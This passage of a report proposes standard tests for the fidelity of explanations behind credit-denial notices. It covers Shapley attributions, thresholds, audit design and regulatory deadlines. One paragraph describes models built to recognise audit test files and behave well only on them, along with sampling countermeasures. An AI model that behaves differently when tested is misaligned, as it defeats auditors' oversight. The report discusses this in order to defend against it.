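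The third benefit is repeatability. If next year's auditor uses the same comparisons, a worse result points to a change in the model, the explainer or the applicants rather than a change in the test.

Standard tests would most help examiners with little specialist training. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for US state agencies, which supervise about 79% of the country's banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. With a standard test, examiners could ask every bank for the same results instead of judging a different method each time.

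### Fidelity depends on the purpose

The most serious objection to standard tests is that no single test suits every explanation. The table shows two claims applied to three attributions for the denied applicant. Each attribution lists delinquency, inquiries, short history and high utilisation, in that order.

| Attribution | Claim: each number is a Shapley share of the 9.5-point gap | Claim: each number is the effect of correcting that problem alone |
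|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.5, 2, 2 | Correct | Wrong by 2 for history and utilisation |
| 3, 2.5, 4, 4 | Wrong; adds up to 13.5 | Correct |
| 5, 4.5, 0, 0 | Wrong, although it adds up to 9.5 | Wrong for all four |

A standard that tested only the effect of correcting single problems would reject accurate Shapley values, and one that tested only the total would accept the false attribution in the last row.

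A standard can avoid both mistakes by specifying a test for each claim and having the lender state which claim it is making. The false attribution then fails the test for either claim, while the other two each pass the test for one.

This answers the technical objection but not the legal one. Regulation B does not settle which of the two claims a denial notice should make. Regulators or courts have to decide that, since more testing cannot resolve it.

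### Companies may optimise for the test

Once a test is public, companies can design explainers to pass it. This is harmless if the test measures the claim directly, since an explainer tuned to predict the effect of correcting each problem gives applicants what they need. The risk arises when the test relies on an average or a proxy. For example, the attribution with the lowest average error over all sixteen combinations misstated the effect of delinquency. A standard should therefore require the individual errors as well as the average.

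A dishonest company could go further and build a model that recognises the artificial files used in a test and behaves well only on those. The experiments with AXE used models of this kind.

The standard can make the method public but let the auditor choose the files and edits at random, after the company has submitted its explanations. If 5% of the explanations are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong explanation. The auditor should also compare test results with past decisions on real files, because the two may not match if the model behaves differently in the test. These measures make cheating harder but do not rule it out, particularly if the company controls the system that answers the auditor's queries.

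### Nobody has validated the thresholds

Setting a pass mark requires evidence that explanations scoring above it are good enough for their purpose. Such evidence is scarce, and results from one dataset do not transfer reliably to another. Two of the three fidelity tests that Barr and colleagues checked did not give steadily worse scores as explanations got worse, so a threshold on either would have meant little.

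Even a sound test may need different limits for different applicants. The record for the denied applicant used an illustrative limit of 0.25 for the mean squared error, or a typical error of 0.5 points in log-odds. That is a fifth of the applicant's margin of 2.5 points above the cut-off. The declined applicant in the Wells Fargo study missed approval by only 0.22, so the same error would be more than twice the margin and could make a denial look like an approval.

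One way to avoid the problem of scale is to count how often an explanation leads to the wrong prediction about a decision, instead of measuring the error in points. But this ignores errors for applicants far from the cut-off, and it doesn't settle how many wrong predictions are too many.

However, some checks need no empirical threshold. An exact Shapley calculation should match an independent recalculation, apart from rounding. A lender's notice is wrong if it lists a factor that the model ignores. A standard could make these checks compulsory now and require lenders to report the results of other checks without setting a pass mark for them.

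### A pass may look like proof of fairness

Suppose a lender's model added 3 points to every woman's score. An explanation that attributed those points to sex would be accurate, stable and easy to understand, so it would pass every test of the explanation even though the model discriminates.

People could easily miss this distinction if they saw only a certificate. In the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, the participants who saw the most supporting material followed more of a discriminatory model's errors. An official certificate might reassure people in the same way.

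The standard should therefore not allow an overall "pass". The auditor can report that the explanation matched the model for a stated purpose, and report the comparison of decisions between groups separately. A warning that such a match does not show fairness would also be sensible, but a standards body should test whether readers heed it before relying on it.

### Three possible designs

| | One universal score | Fixed procedure with declared choices | Sector-specific tests |
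|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the standard | Tests, weights and pass mark | Steps, sampling, and what to report | The claim, reference and tests for one kind of decision |
| Left to the company | Almost nothing | The claim, reference and grouping of features, with reasons | Little, within that sector |
| What people can compare | Every system, but on a number with no clear meaning | Results for the same claim | Companies in the same sector |
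| Main weakness | A good result can hide a failure | Companies can declare convenient choices | Each sector needs its own evidence and upkeep |

A universal score is the hardest option to defend, although it is the easiest to use. It would have to favour either Shapley shares or the effects of single corrections, even though each is right for a different claim. It would also have to let stability offset a loss of fidelity, when no amount of stability can make up for a notice that names the wrong factor.

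Sector-specific tests can be much more precise. In network security, the published rules of internet protocols determine which records are impossible, so a standard could forbid explainers from using such records. Credit data have some similar rules, such as the link between balance, limit and utilisation, but X-rays have no equivalent set of rules.

Even credit may be too broad a sector for a single standard. A US notice has to name the principal reasons for a denial, whereas the EU Court of Justice would accept information about how different data would have changed the result. The same lender could therefore need to test its stated reasons in the US and its what-if statements in the EU. Sector standards should start from a legal purpose as well as an industry.

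A fixed procedure with declared choices is the best starting point, because it does not need validated thresholds or agreement on one meaning of fidelity. But a lender can still pick whichever reference suits it, and declaring that choice does not make it a good one. Five approved references gave the denied applicant five different attributions.

Three rules would limit this freedom. The lender should record its choices before seeing any results, and choose the reference by the same rule for every applicant for a given product. It should also repeat the calculation with a second reasonable reference and report how often the main reasons change. As evidence builds up, regulators could make the most defensible choices mandatory for a particular purpose, such as US denial notices. Sector standards would then develop from this procedure, so that each sector would not have to start from nothing.

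### A minimum set of checks

The set of checks below is this report's synthesis of the evidence, and no standards body has adopted it. Each check targets a fault that the others could miss.

| Check | Fault it can catch | What a standard can fix now | What needs validation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Numbers that could mean several things | The required details, recorded before testing | The best reference for each legal purpose |
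| 2. Recalculate the attribution | False numbers that add up to the right total | A match, apart from rounding, for exact methods | The acceptable variation for methods that sample |
| 3. Rescore the file | Numbers that give wrong forecasts | Correct each named problem alone, then all together, and report the claimed and actual effects | The largest acceptable error |
| 4. Confirm that the model uses each named factor | Reasons that played no part in the score | A fail if changing the factor never affects the score, alone or in combination | How many combinations to try in a large model |
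| 5. Count impossible files | Results based on records that no applicant could have | Report the share of altered files that break known rules | The highest acceptable share |
| 6. Repeat the explanation and alter the input slightly | Reasons that depend on chance, or that hide a real change | At least 50 reruns for methods that sample; compare changes in the attribution with changes in the model's response | What counts as a slight alteration, and how much variation to allow |
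| 7. Try the explainer on models with and without planted faults | Missed faults and false alarms | The procedure, with both error rates reported | The acceptable error rates, and whether success carries over to subtler faults |
| 8. Test the intended readers | Accurate explanations that people misread | A comparison group, and questions with different correct answers | Pass marks, and how well professionals do |
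| 9. Report failures and limits | Selective reporting, and a pass mistaken for proof of fairness | A list of every test tried and every excluded use | Whether readers act on the information |

Check 3 needs to include the actual effects even if the lender claims only to divide up the gap. Accurate Shapley values would still pass, but the check would show where the notice needs an extra sentence.

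Check 4 includes combinations because a factor can matter even when changing it alone has no effect. For example, if the penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one doesn't remove it.

The standard set of tests leaves out agreement between explainers, experts' opinions about which reasons look sensible, and ROAR (remove and retrain), because none of them directly tests whether an explanation describes the model that made the decision. Retraining belongs in the audit only if the lender claims that its methods would produce the same reasons again.

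Most of the checks on individual denials take little computation. When a denial has two named reasons, check 3 needs four scores: the original, one for each correction, and one with both corrections. A sample of 59 such denials would need 236 scores. Recalculating exact Shapley values takes far more computation, up to about a million scores per applicant for a model with 20 separate features. A small lender could recalculate the values for fewer files, use a faster exact method designed for its type of model, or choose a simpler model.

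Checks 1 to 4 apply to each denial in the sample. The lender can run checks 5 to 7 once for each combination of model and explainer, and again after either changes. Check 8 applies to each format of notice. An outside auditor needs query access for check 3 and permission to train models for check 7, so a standard that requires these checks must also include provisions for that access.

### Setting thresholds later

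The entries in the last column of the table need studies that no single auditor can run. Several lenders could provide models, and researchers could plant faults of different sizes in copies of them. Practising validators would examine the copies using explanations of varying accuracy. If validators began to miss faults or make wrong forecasts once the explanations' error passed a certain size, regulators would have evidence for a limit on that error. They should then test the limit on models from lenders that took no part in the study.

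Besides Project Noor, two official processes offer a chance to standardise tests. The US agencies announced in April 2026 that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and could use them to describe a common procedure.

The deadlines are a reason to start with procedures. Canadian institutions need their own explainability requirements by 1 May 2027, and Article 13 applies to new credit systems in the EU seven months later. If authorities wait for complete evidence, firms will already have built incompatible tests. But firms may spend years meeting pass marks that nobody has shown to matter if authorities publish them at once. Authorities could require the first four checks and full reporting now, label any numerical limits as provisional,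 and set a date for testing them against new data.
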